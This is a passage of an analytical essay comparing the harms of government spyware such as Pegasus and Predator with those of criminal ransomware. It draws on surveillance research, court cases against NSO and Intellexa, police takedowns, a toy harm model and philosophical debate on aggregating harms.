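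Each county with the cameras detained about 0.1 more people a year for political reasons, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. Xu describes this as almost doubling the number of political prisoners. The result holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but the data can't show which.

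Xu also found a possible harm to people who weren't involved in politics. In places that completed the system's first phase early, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4 to 12 percent more than elsewhere, while welfare spending grew more slowly. This fits Xu's theory that a government able to identify its opponents has less need to buy everyone else's goodwill.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether police facial recognition reduces protest. They used 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Police buy more of this technology after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it could make it look useless or even harmful. To avoid this problem, the researchers identified the weather conditions that made local unrest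 more likely, especially when there was unrest elsewhere in the country, and checked whether those conditions had less effect where police already had more facial recognition.

When a locality's police had one standard deviation more facial recognition technology, a measure of how much localities typically differ, the effect of the weather was a quarter smaller, and it was about half as large when police had also bought cameras. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to better-run local governments. But police didn't buy the technology at random, and the estimate for facial recognition alone is only weakly significant in some versions of the analysis.

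Both Chinese studies concern systems that monitor whole populations, so their numbers can't be applied to Pegasus. A few hundred spyware licences won't identify everyone at a protest in a square, though one may be enough to read the group chat where organisers decide where to hold it. The finding that police detain more opponents when they can identify them still applies. The damage to a movement then depends on how easily it can replace the people it loses. A party that relies on one campaign manager is more vulnerable than Serbia's students, who made decisions in large open meetings.

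### Elections and trials

Poland's 2019 parliamentary election is one of the clearest cases of spying on a campaign. Krzysztof Brejza was running the main opposition campaign, and Citizen Lab later found that attackers had hacked his phone with Pegasus 33 times between April and October. During the campaign, state television broadcast doctored versions of messages stolen from his phone. Anyone with access to the phone could also have followed the opposition's plans.

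The governing party, Law and Justice, won by about 16 percentage points, far more than one set of leaked messages could plausibly explain. But it won only 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, so even a small effect on the vote could have decided whether it kept its majority. Nobody has measured whether the leaked messages affected the vote.

The closest evidence comes from Venezuela, where in 2004 the government gave officials a list of several million voters who had petitioned to remove President Hugo Chávez from office. Xu cites research by Hsieh and colleagues showing that the earnings of people identified as his opponents then fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. The government didn't need spyware to get the names, and the researchers measured livelihoods rather than votes. Still, punishment this effective gives other people a good reason to keep their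 politics private.

A government that reads a defence lawyer's messages could learn the defence's strategy and find its witnesses. In 2022 Citizen Lab reported that Pegasus had infected the phone of Gonzalo Boye, a lawyer for the former Catalan president Carles Puigdemont. There is no public evidence that this changed the outcome of a case, but a trial in which one side can read the other's messages is unfair whatever the verdict.

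The argument that spying on a few people harms many others has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step in the argument | Best evidence | Measured or inferred for spyware? |
|---|---|---|
| People who know about surveillance read and say less | Penney on Wikipedia; Karpa in Kazakhstan | Inferred from other surveillance |
| Journalists nobody has hacked become afraid, and sources hold back | Interviews by Di Salvo and CPJ | Reported for spyware, but not counted |
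| Governments that can identify opponents detain more of them | Xu on Chinese counties | Inferred from databases and cameras |
| Identifying protesters reduces protest | Beraja and colleagues on facial recognition | Inferred, and the technology works very differently |
| Stolen messages change votes or verdicts | Individual cases, such as Brejza's | Inferred |

### When spying backfires

Exposure can also hurt the government that did the spying. In 1972 men working for Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building to plant listening devices. Nixon won the election easily, but the scandal forced him to resign two years later.

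Spyware has also caused political scandals. In May 2022 Spain dismissed its intelligence chief after revelations about Pegasus attacks on Catalan politicians and the Spanish prime minister. That August, the head of Greece's intelligence service and a senior aide to Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis resigned within hours of each other, after an opposition party leader discovered an attempt to infect his phone with Predator. The intelligence service had separately tapped his phone.

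Voters didn't necessarily punish the governments involved. Mitsotakis's party won both Greek elections in 2023 with about 41 percent of the vote, roughly double its nearest rival's share or more. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party kept its two-thirds majority in April 2022, nine months after journalists revealed that Pegasus had been used against Panyi and others. Voters had many other concerns, so the scandals may still have hurt these governments, but the results show that a government can survive one.

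A scandal also needs newspapers willing to publish it and an opposition or courts able to pursue it. CIMA, an American centre that supports independent media, concludes that the chilling effect of spyware is strongest in countries with weak legal protection for journalists and a history of restricting speech. A scandal is also least likely to bring anyone down in those countries, so backlash probably offers them the least protection.

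Surveillance doesn't always stop a movement. In October 2026 Aleksandar Vučić conceded defeat to the student-led movement in Serbia's parliamentary election, although spyware had targeted some of its members that year. Movements can also adapt. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026), from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes a turn towards "self-shielded contestation", or protest in which people protect themselves from identification. But an organiser who hides from the police is also harder for new supporters to find.

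Fear can also make surveillance less useful to the government. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that systems trained on a frightened population misjudge who is a threat, because they learn from evasive and censored data. Spyware partly avoids this problem by collecting what people say in private. But once activists learn that their phones may be infected, they can leave the phones outside when they meet, and the government can't hear the conversations it most wanted to record.

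## Who can stop the harm, and what can victims recover?

A company hit by ransomware can call the police, who have no stake in protecting the attackers. A Serbian activist who finds Pegasus on a phone may have to report it to the government that probably put it there. Police often can't reach a ransomware gang, and some spyware victims live abroad or outlast the government that spied on them. Even so, whether victims must turn to their attacker for help affects nearly every remedy they might seek.

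| | Ransomware victim | Spyware victim |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The attackers announce themselves | A warning from Apple or WhatsApp, or a specialist's examination, often months later |
| Repair | Rebuild from backups, or unlock the files with a key | Update or replace the phone; nobody can recall what the attackers copied |
| Investigation | Police want to find the attackers, but many are abroad | Police may work for the suspect, and governments cite national security |
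| Punishment | Some arrests, mostly outside the gangs' safe havens | Rare, and more likely for sellers than for the officials who chose the targets |
| Compensation | Insurance, and occasionally a recovered ransom | Lawsuits that take years |

### What the police can do about ransomware

In 2022 the FBI got inside the network of a ransomware group called Hive and spent about six months quietly passing decryption keys to its victims. The US Justice Department said this spared them $130 million in ransom demands. American investigators have also recovered ransoms, including most of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, paid in 2021 to unlock its systems. Spyware targets get help mainly from technology companies and a few research groups.

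Police also attack the services that gangs depend on. Operation Endgame, a multinational police campaign that began in 2024, has disrupted ransomware servers, programs that steal passwords and networks that deliver malicious software. In June 2026 police announced action against SocGholish, which used hacked websites to offer visitors fake software updates. Criminals often used the resulting access for ransomware attacks. Police took down 106 servers and domains, and the Dutch police cleaned 14,971 websites built with WordPress, a publishing program.

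Some of these services soon came back. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, compares the Endgame campaign to mowing a lawn. Endgame took down Bumblebee, a program that installs other malicious software, in May 2024. Bumblebee was back by October, and Endgame hit it again in May 2025. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six.

Even so, the takedowns slowed criminals. When police shut down some programs, customers moved to a password stealer called Rhadamanthys. Police disrupted that too in November 2025, and its customers had to rebuild their methods around something else. The security company Proofpoint, whose analysis Uren cites, also found that takedowns made criminals distrust one another and led some sellers to restrict who could buy from them. These effects probably hurt newcomers more than established gangs.

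It is hard to say how many attacks Endgame has prevented. Gangs claimed more victims in 2025, the operation's second year, but the number might have risen faster without it.

Police keep going after servers instead of people mainly because suspects have safe havens. In 2024 the United States charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running LockBit and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, and many gangs avoid Russian victims, so Russian police have little reason to act. Suspects are less protected when they travel. In October 2026 Japan confirmed the arrest of a Russian member of the ransomware group Qilin and the suspect's extradition to Germany.

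### Backups, insurance and refusing to pay

A victim with good backups can restore its systems without the attackers' cooperation. The backups have to be somewhere an intruder can't reach, because intruders may try to disable them, as the Beast gang did with a script in its toolkit. Backups can't undo the theft of files, so they have become less useful now that some gangs only steal data.

Insurance spreads the cost of an attack. It can pay for specialists, lost income and sometimes the ransom, though ransom payments also help fund later attacks. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance when attackers stopped its factories in 2025. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company and its suppliers, which is a kind of support no spyware victim can expect.

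Refusing to pay helps other potential victims by making attacks less profitable, but the gang may then publish the victim's files. The falling payment rates suggest that more victims now accept that risk. Total payments barely fell in 2025, though, so these refusals haven't put the gangs out of business.

All of this mainly helps the organisation that was attacked. Patients depend on the hospital's recovery, and if they come to harm, they may have nobody to sue but the hospital. Teiranni Kidd sued an Alabama hospital over the death of her daughter, who was born there during a ransomware attack in 2019 and died the following year. She alleged that the attack kept staff from seeing signs of distress on the baby's heart monitor. The hospital denied wrongdoing.

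### The Greek convictions

Greece has gone further than any other EU country in punishing spyware abuse. On 26 February 2026, a court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, the company behind Predator, including its founder, Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence. One victim, the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis, had spent almost five years trying to get a ruling. Rijtano (2026) calls the verdict the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, an investigation for the Italian outlet IrpiMedia.

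The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that each of the four defendants received 126 years and eight months, while Rozen gives that as the combined total. None of them would serve more than eight years, however, and the court suspended the sentences pending an appeal. Skai.gr's *Στο αρχείο η νέα μήνυση για τις υποκλοπές* (2026) gives 11 December 2026 as the date of the appeal trial.

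The court convicted people on the selling side, but nobody has established who ordered the surveillance. Dilian says the technology went only to governments, which were responsible for how they used it. He has an interest in saying so, but if governments were the only customers, the people who chose the targets are still unpunished. Greece's intelligence service, EYP, had separately monitored Koukakis. The government denies any political involvement.

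The trial court sent the case back to prosecutors for further investigation, but they have since declined to pursue it. In August the Supreme Court prosecutor, Evangelos Bakelas, found no grounds to reopen the file, according to iefimerida.gr's *Ο εισαγγελέας του Αρείου Πάγου δεν ανασύρει από το αρχείο τη δικογραφία* (2026). In September a senior EYP official, Ioannis Papadopoulos, filed a complaint asking for an investigation into possible espionage. Bakelas shelved that too, reasoning that Papadopoulos had offered no new evidence and that a job at EYP wasn't enough to justify an inquiry, as Skai.gr reported in November. That standard is normal for a prosecutor, but it is hard to meet when the relevant evidence is in the intelligence service's own files.

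Koukakis has taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights. According to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026), he argues that the authorities failed to investigate independently and effectively. The court can find a violation and award compensation, but it can't convict anyone.

Eight other victims are suing Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, with a hearing due in April 2027. Their lawyer, Zacharias Kesses, says more lawsuits will follow. Most targets have kept quiet so far. Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026), a November interview with Kesses, covers the silence of 87 of them and what he sees as gaps in the prosecutors' inquiry.

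### Secrecy in other European countries

Victims in Spain and Hungary told Rijtano that they couldn't obtain even basic information about their surveillance, because the authorities cited national security. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 11 rights groups filed in an American case against NSO, cites a January 2026 report in El País that Israel had blocked a Spanish judicial investigation into Pegasus. In this case, Israel's refusal to cooperate shielded a company whose exports it licenses, much as Russia shelters ransomware suspects from foreign police.

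Italy's parliamentary oversight committee acknowledged that the intelligence services had targeted three activists, Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio, and found the surveillance lawful. The three dispute that it was justified, but victims have difficulty winning redress for surveillance that the official overseer has approved.

A change of government can help. Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, and in February 2026 prosecutors charged two former intelligence chiefs over the use of Pegasus. Both deny wrongdoing. But as Rozen describes them, the charges concern a failure to check that Pegasus could keep classified information secure, not the decision to spy on opposition politicians. One of those politicians, Krzysztof Brejza, told Rijtano that the operators had obtained 85,000 of his messages, covering ten years.

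After its inquiry into Pegasus, the European Parliament recommended in June 2023 an EU fund for victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine phones and produce evidence for courts. It also wanted governments to notify people they had put under surveillance and to give independent bodies the data needed to investigate abuses. More than three years later, "nothing has been done", according to Saskia Bricmont, a member of the inquiry. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, which gives governments a legal argument for resisting EU intervention. But that doesn't explain the failure to create the laboratory or the fund, since neither would require anyone to disclose a secret.

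Victims who have fled abroad sometimes do better, because courts there have less reason to protect the government that hacked them. In January 2026 the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay about £3 million to Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in Britain whose phones had been infected with Pegasus. Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part in the case, so he may struggle to collect the money.

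### WhatsApp against NSO

WhatsApp's case against NSO has lasted seven years, even though WhatsApp has far more money than any journalist. It sued in October 2019 over the attack on about 1,400 devices and won on liability in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded it $444,719 for its losses and $167.3 million in punitive damages.

Judge Phyllis Hamilton then cut the punitive award to nine times the losses. CyberScoop's *WhatsApp wins injunction against NSO Group* reports that she thought courts had seen too few cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190. The award goes to WhatsApp and its parent company, not to the people whose phones were attacked. Divided among 1,400 devices, it would come to about $3,200 per device.

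The injunction that Hamilton issued in October 2025 may matter more than the money. It bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts or selling technology that works through WhatsApp, and orders it to destroy the code it already has. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. The court refused to suspend it in December. According to Citizen Lab, someone began using Pegasus on the Serbian student's phone that same month. The attack went through Apple's iMessage, which the injunction doesn't cover.

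Enforcing the order has been difficult even on WhatsApp. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had found 23 new accounts with technical signs of NSO testing, as well as malicious links. Its investigator didn't explain in detail how he had connected them to NSO, because that would teach spyware companies how to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton refused the request for lack of "clear and convincing evidence". Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, points out that she found only that WhatsApp hadn't proved a violation, not that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

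Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. In *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now says requiring these disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". The judge's position is also reasonable, since a court can't punish a company on evidence that nobody outside the accuser can check. Sealing the evidence would help only partly, because NSO's lawyers would normally need to see it to reply.

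NSO has appealed against the liability findings, the damages and the injunction. Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) lists the appeal as still at the written-argument stage, and the injunction remains in force.

### Sanctions and American buyers

In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the foreign companies on it. In 2024 it imposed stronger sanctions on people and businesses linked to Intellexa. Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026) reports that the Treasury later lifted the sanctions on three of those people. Dilian remained under sanctions. The Greek court convicted one of the three about two months after the removals. Five members of Congress asked for an explanation of the removals, and the Treasury didn't answer Rozen's questions about its reasons.

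The blacklisting seems to have hurt NSO. Lenders had extended the company roughly $500 million, but CTech's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* reported a sale price of several tens of millions. The buyers are American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds, and the deal needed approval from Israel's defence ministry. The new chairman is David Friedman, who was US ambassador to Israel under Donald Trump. According to Kabri, in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*, executives hope the sale will help get the company off the blacklist.

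Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump* explains that an American corporate structure could make NSO's Entity List designation redundant, because the list applies only to foreign companies. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). Office of Rep. Summer Lee's *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* demands documents and a briefing, and notes that NSO has told a court that American agencies' use of Pegasus is foreseeable.

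AE Industrial Partners, an American investment firm, bought Paragon in a deal reported in December 2024. The US immigration agency ICE had signed a $2 million contract with Paragon a few months earlier. The Biden administration paused the contract for review, and the Trump administration let it go ahead in 2025.

American ownership could make spyware companies easier to hold to account, since American courts and regulators would have more power over them. It could also give them a very large new customer, the U.S. government. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that privacy advocates fear the administration will lift the restrictions on NSO too.

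### Are closed tools easier to regulate?

Closed tools have a fair number of sellers, which weakens the common argument that they are easier to regulate than open ones because their sellers are few and known. DFRLab mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, of which 49 are spyware vendors and most are investors, individuals and related companies. Having few suppliers isn't unique to closed tools either, since ten varieties of ransomware accounted for most of the payments in FinCEN's data.

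Harm from a closed tool is easier to stop when its maker is known. NSO, which makes Pegasus, has directors, lenders and a legal address, so a court can give it orders and a government can cut it off from technology. This pressure is more effective because Pegasus depends on NSO's continuing work. Nobody can do the same to every person who has a copy of the open tool Mimikatz. Open tools can still be controlled to some extent. Fortra, the maker of Cobalt Strike, worked with Microsoft and the police to take down servers running pirated copies, and said in 2025 that the number of such copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years.

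The governments that regulate closed tools often buy them or gain from their sale. Access Now cites *New York Times* reports that Israel used its export controls to block spyware for Ukraine and Estonia because it feared Russia's reaction, but that Israeli companies helped Saudi Arabia spy even after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. A government can evidently stop a sale when it wants to. So although spyware is easy to regulate, regulation gives little protection to a dissident whom no powerful government wants to protect.

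### What can be undone

At least in principle, victims can rebuild their computers and recover their money. Jaguar Land Rover began restarting its factories after about five weeks, though a supplier's worker who lost a job in the meantime may not have got it back. An infected phone is even easier to replace, which the owner can do in an afternoon.

Neither group of victims can make stolen information secret again. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, but a dialysis patient can't change a medical history, and a journalist can't make the police forget a source's name. The damage from ransomware that only locks files can mostly be undone, but as gangs turn to stealing data instead, their victims' losses become more like those of spyware victims.

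A journalist who knows what the attackers took can at least warn the people it exposes, but Teixeira Cândido in Angola couldn't do this. The police logs that Hinako Sugiyama proposed would help victims like him limit the damage, as long as an independent body could read them. They would help even if nobody found out who had ordered the surveillance.

A court can compensate the family of someone who died in an attacked hospital or free a political prisoner, but it can't reverse the death or return the years in prison. Harm to an election can be partly reversed. Voters can remove a government later, as they did in Poland in 2023, but they can't undo what it did in the meantime. A court could in theory annul a tainted vote, but only if the evidence arrived in time, and Citizen Lab's findings about Brejza's phone came out more than two years after the 2019 election.

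## Which kind of harm is worse?

Few authors have directly compared the harms of spyware and ransomware. Human rights groups mostly study spyware, while security companies, police and health economists mostly study ransomware. Each group argues that its own problem is serious, but not that it is worse than the other. Anyone who wants to rank the two has to combine separate arguments about each.

There is also no agreed way to measure either harm. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Addressing the gap in measuring the harm of cyberattacks* (2022), no standard method existed for tracking how cyberattacks affect people. The CyberPeace Institute, a Swiss organisation that helps victims of cyberattacks, has argued before a UN working group that such a method would help hold attackers to account.

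### Ways of classifying cyber harm

Some classifications sort harm by kind. One from UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, lists political or governmental harm separately from physical, psychological, economic, reputational and cultural harm. A sabotaged election campaign would count as political harm, but the list provides no way to work out how many sabotaged campaigns are as bad as one closed hospital.

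Others sort harm by its distance from the attack. For *The Scourge of Ransomware*, MacColl, Hüsch and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 people from organisations hit by ransomware and 22 specialists, such as lawyers, insurers and police officers. They call harm to the attacked organisation and its staff first-order harm. Second-order harm falls on people and companies that depend on the organisation, and third-order harm is the cumulative effect on the economy, society and national security. The same scheme would work for spyware, with first-order harm to a hacked reporter, second-order harm to her sources and third-order harm to the public.

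*Targeting, Infecting, Surveilling, Harming* (Cardillo, Fischer and Kekre, 2023), from a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, is the most systematic attempt to classify the harm from spyware. The researchers searched public sources for attacks between 2013 and 2023, found 53 with 216 targets, and recorded what had happened to each target.

| Harm recorded | Targets, out of 216 |
|---|---|
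| Infection of a device | 164 |
| Social or political harm, such as a smear campaign | 20 |
| Severe psychological harm | 17 |
| Physical harm, often through prosecution or detention | 8 |
| Financial harm | 6 |

The share of spyware targets who suffer severe psychological harm may be higher than the recorded 8 percent, because most of the reports that Cardillo and colleagues used described only the infection. Later harm came up only when a journalist had interviewed the victim. It is also uncertain whether the spyware led to the harms that were recorded. Bahraini intelligence officers tortured the blogger Yusuf Al-Jamri in 2017, but nobody knows whether Pegasus infected his phone before or after that. The researchers did not score the severity of each harm, because no accepted scale exists and the same attack can affect two people very differently.

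Scales exist for measuring the harm of crime. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Developing a harm index for individual victims of cybercrime* scores 17 common cybercrimes using victims' answers to a 2023 survey about 34 possible effects on their health, finances, social life, legal position and daily routine. It found that 10.9 percent of the victims accounted for 57.7 percent of the harm. On average, a victim in that group suffered about eleven times as much harm as one outside it, so a count of victims is a poor measure of how much harm a crime does.

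The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which estimated the damage from the Jaguar Land Rover attack, grades British incidents by their financial impact and the number of organisations affected, according to Wired-Gov. Secretly reading every message on an opposition leader's phone would hardly register on that scale. The scale is intended for economic damage, so this isn't a fault, but the choice of scale can determine which harm ranks as worse before anyone has looked at a case.

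### A simple model

A short formula helps to show what a fair comparison would need:

H = a × (n / d) × (s + m × c)

H is the harm in a year that is due to the way people hold a tool. The other letters stand for these quantities:

- n is the number of documented victims.
- d is the share of cases that come to light, so n / d estimates the true number of victims.
- s is the harm to each victim.
- m is the number of other people affected for each victim, and c is the harm to each of them.
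- a is the share of the harm that is due to the tool being open or closed, and that a different arrangement would have prevented.

All the values in the next table are invented. One unit of harm is what a typical ransomware victim suffers.

| Invented case | n | d | s | m × c | a | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1,600 |
| Repression | 500 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 × 0.05 = 1 | 0.5 | 7,500 |
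| Repression, with different guesses for d and a | 500 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 × 0.05 = 1 | 0.1 | 300 |
| Crime, if fewer cases come to light | 8,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 8,000 |
| Crime, if each attack also affects 100 other people | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 0.1 | 9,600 |

In the first two rows, repression does almost five times as much harm as crime. Nearly all of that gap comes from *a*, without which the totals would be 16,000 for crime and 15,000 for repression. In the third row, *d* is five times higher and *a* is five times lower, so the harm from repression falls to a twenty-fifth and crime does much more harm. The ranking therefore depends mainly on *a* and *d*, the quantities we know least about.

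#### How little we know about the inputs

The share of crimes that become known matters just as much with real data. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) start one estimate from the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. They multiply this by 3.8 because the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one. The worldwide total is then about $630 billion if victims report 10 percent of their losses, but about $70 billion if they report 90 percent.

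Lukosiute and colleagues cite estimates that businesses report 10 to 18 percent of cybercrimes. That is far below the 0.5 in the first row, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, because a ransomware case can come to light without the victim reporting it. The gang may publish the victim's name.

For spyware, the true number of victims is even harder to estimate. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that Citizen Lab didn't forensically confirm its first Pegasus infection of the year until September. Citizen Lab's finding about the rector of the University of Belgrade followed in October. A count of 500 is only plausible if it includes people who received a warning from Apple. NSO also deliberately makes detection harder. Amnesty International describes a private network that relays the attack and the stolen data so that neither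 the target nor an investigator can easily identify the customer.

Meister, in *Staatstrojaner Pegasus wird alle 40 Minuten eingesetzt*, reports one figure from NSO for total use. The company told a European Parliament committee in 2022 that almost 50 countries were using Pegasus 12,000 to 13,000 times a year. This includes lawful uses, and it counts attacks, not people. (One Salvadoran journalist, Julia Gavarrete, had her phone infected 18 times in 2021.) It still allows a rough check on the invented numbers, and neither implies an absurd rate of abuse. If Pegasus were the only spyware and every attack hit a different person, 5,000 wrongly targeted victims a year would mean that about 40 percent of its use was abusive, and 1,000 would mean about 8 percent.

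Even the meaning of n is disputed, because people disagree about who is a legitimate target. NSO argued in an American court that its customers may target any high-ranking government or military official, according to The Record's *Government and military officials fair targets of Pegasus spyware in all cases*. By that standard, the hacking of Pere Aragonès, who became president of Catalonia, might not count as abuse. Aragonès called it an attack on all Catalan citizens and institutions.

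The model also assumes that undiscovered cases are as harmful as known ones, although the worst cases are probably more likely to come to light, and people who never learn of an infection don't suffer the fear that many known victims describe. Setting s to 2 in the repression rows assumes that we already know how much worse it is to have the police read your messages than to have a gang lock your company's files, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

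### The case that crime is worse

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Open tools can account for only part of this total, because it includes online fraud, much of which requires no hacking. But the total leaves out deaths, interrupted business and lost trust. There is no comparable figure for spyware, but its direct costs to victims are surely a tiny fraction of those of cybercrime.

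The case rests on harm to people's health and daily lives as well as on money. When a ransomware gang attacked Ireland's public health service in 2021, radiation therapy stopped at five centres and 513 patients had their cancer treatment disrupted, according to MacColl and colleagues. Some patients have probably died because of ransomware attacks on hospitals. After an attack on Hackney Council in London, a disabled resident couldn't get social care for several months and was unable to wash herself. A family of seven reportedly had to leave their home because the council couldn't update their housing benefit. MacColl and colleagues found that such harm falls disproportionately on people who were already vulnerable.

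There is a strong argument that ransomware is the worse harm, because it harms far more people than spyware does, most of its victims had no part in any dispute, and the worst-off suffer as gravely as a persecuted journalist.

#### Do small harms add up?

Many people object to this sort of counting because they think we should spare one person a terrible harm rather than spare any number of people a trivial one. On this view, a million stolen email addresses could never outweigh one activist's years in prison.

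*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) sets out the philosopher Derek Parfit's reply that refusing to add up small benefits can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we can give either an extra year of life to one person or an extra minute each to a million others. Someone who refuses to add up the minutes will choose the year. Now suppose we face this choice a million times, with each person taking one turn as the candidate for the year. Choosing the year every time gives everyone one extra year, while choosing the minutes every time gives everyone about a million minutes, or almost two years.

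This reply works well when different people face the grave harm each time. Ransomware is somewhat like that, because almost anyone could be in a hospital on the day of an attack. But political spying exposes the same journalists and activists to the grave harm each time, so they can't expect to benefit in the long run. Parfit's argument shows that small harms can matter a lot in total, but it gives the activist no reason to accept prison so that other people can avoid small losses.

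Many philosophers prefer a compromise called limited aggregation, on which smaller harms can outweigh a larger one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, explains that these philosophers would save one life rather than any number of fingers, but some number of arms rather than one life. Brown (2019), in *Is close enough good enough?*, examines this "Close Enough View".

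The philosopher Joe Horton argues that every version of limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". In some versions, a group with the strongest claim to our help could apparently lose its priority after more people with serious claims joined it, which is very odd. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* is an attempt to answer him.

If limited aggregation is roughly right, the much larger number of crime victims is not enough to show that crime is worse. The nearly 42 million American patients whose records were exposed between 2016 and 2021 would count for little against one political prisoner, unless the exposure did them serious harm. MacColl and colleagues found little sign that ransomware gangs systematically use stolen personal data for fraud, so the exposure probably did most of these patients no serious harm. The deaths and interrupted cancer treatments would still count in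 full, but there are far fewer of them.

According to *On Limited Aggregation*, the philosopher Michael Otsuka thinks we should not add together the complaints of many people who each face a low risk of death and weigh them against the complaint of one person who is certain to suffer a serious harm. An attack on a hospital seems to raise each patient's risk of dying by about one percentage point. If that counts as low, Otsuka's view favours the dissident who is sure to go to prison. But among 5,000 such patients, that increase means about 50 more deaths. It seems wrong to ignore these deaths because nobody could have named the victims in advance, so I would count them as 50 deaths rather than as 5,000 small risks.

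Financial losses are also hard to compare with wrongful imprisonment. No loss of company profits is as bad as locking up an innocent person, but lost money can also lead to other harms. A council that spends its reserves on new computers has less to spend on care for disabled residents, and a supplier's worker may lose a job. Some of the $500 billion therefore represents damage to people's health and security, though nobody has worked out how much.

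The weakest point in the case is the link between ransomware and open tools. Criminals could replace many of these tools, and publishing some of them leads to useful fixes, so publication may add little harm or even reduce it. Ransomware could then be the worse problem overall even if publishing hacking tools caused little or none of the damage.

### The case that repression is worse

More than 80 percent of the spyware targets that Cardillo and colleagues recorded worked in advocacy, the media or politics. People in these fields uncover corruption, defend prisoners and try to vote governments out. Citizen Lab found that targets in Serbia in 2026 included a prosecutor who had investigated official corruption. If spying makes such people less effective, other abuses last longer and hurt people who were never spied on.

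Ghassan Halaika works for a Palestinian human rights organisation. In an interview that Cardillo and colleagues cite, he said the surveillance of his phone had exposed confidential work on possible war crimes cases at the International Criminal Court and had hurt some of his contacts. Counts of spyware victims leave out people harmed indirectly, such as someone who loses a case because a witness withdrew.

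Spyware may even protect ordinary criminals. Gunmen killed the Mexican journalist Javier Valdez, who investigated drug cartels, in May 2017. Two days later, one of his colleagues received a message with a link to Pegasus, and within ten days of the murder his widow, Griselda Triana, was receiving such messages too. If reporters stop investigating the cartels because they fear surveillance as well as murder, the harm spyware does includes some of the cartels' crime.

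This damage is also hard to correct from inside the system, because a government can obstruct inquiries into its own spying, as Rijtano found in Europe. A ransomware gang can close a hospital for weeks, but it usually can't stop the health ministry from investigating the attack.

But this case relies on the claim that spying on one person affects many others, and most measurements of chilling effects come from other kinds of surveillance. In the invented example, the harm from repression would look overwhelming if 20 other people each suffered half a unit of harm, but if they suffered none, only the harm to the victims themselves would count.

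The argument also relies on adding up small harms. The 20 people in the model each suffer only 0.05 units, but together they count for half as much as the victim. Someone who dismisses the theft of millions of medical records as trivial can't consistently add up the slight unease of millions of newspaper readers. A better argument is that a free press or an honest court is a shared institution whose loss isn't a sum of small losses. But that argument needs evidence that spying has weakened the institution, and in Serbia the movement that the spies targeted won the election.

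Ransomware can also weaken institutions. RUSI's *Beyond the Bottom Line* cites research that found local people's trust in the government and security agencies fell sharply after an attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf. MacColl and colleagues list lost trust in the police and the normalisation of cybercrime among the harms to society. But ransomware gangs don't single out people who expose abuses, so the damage is probably less useful to a government that wants to stay in power.

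#### Rights and benefits

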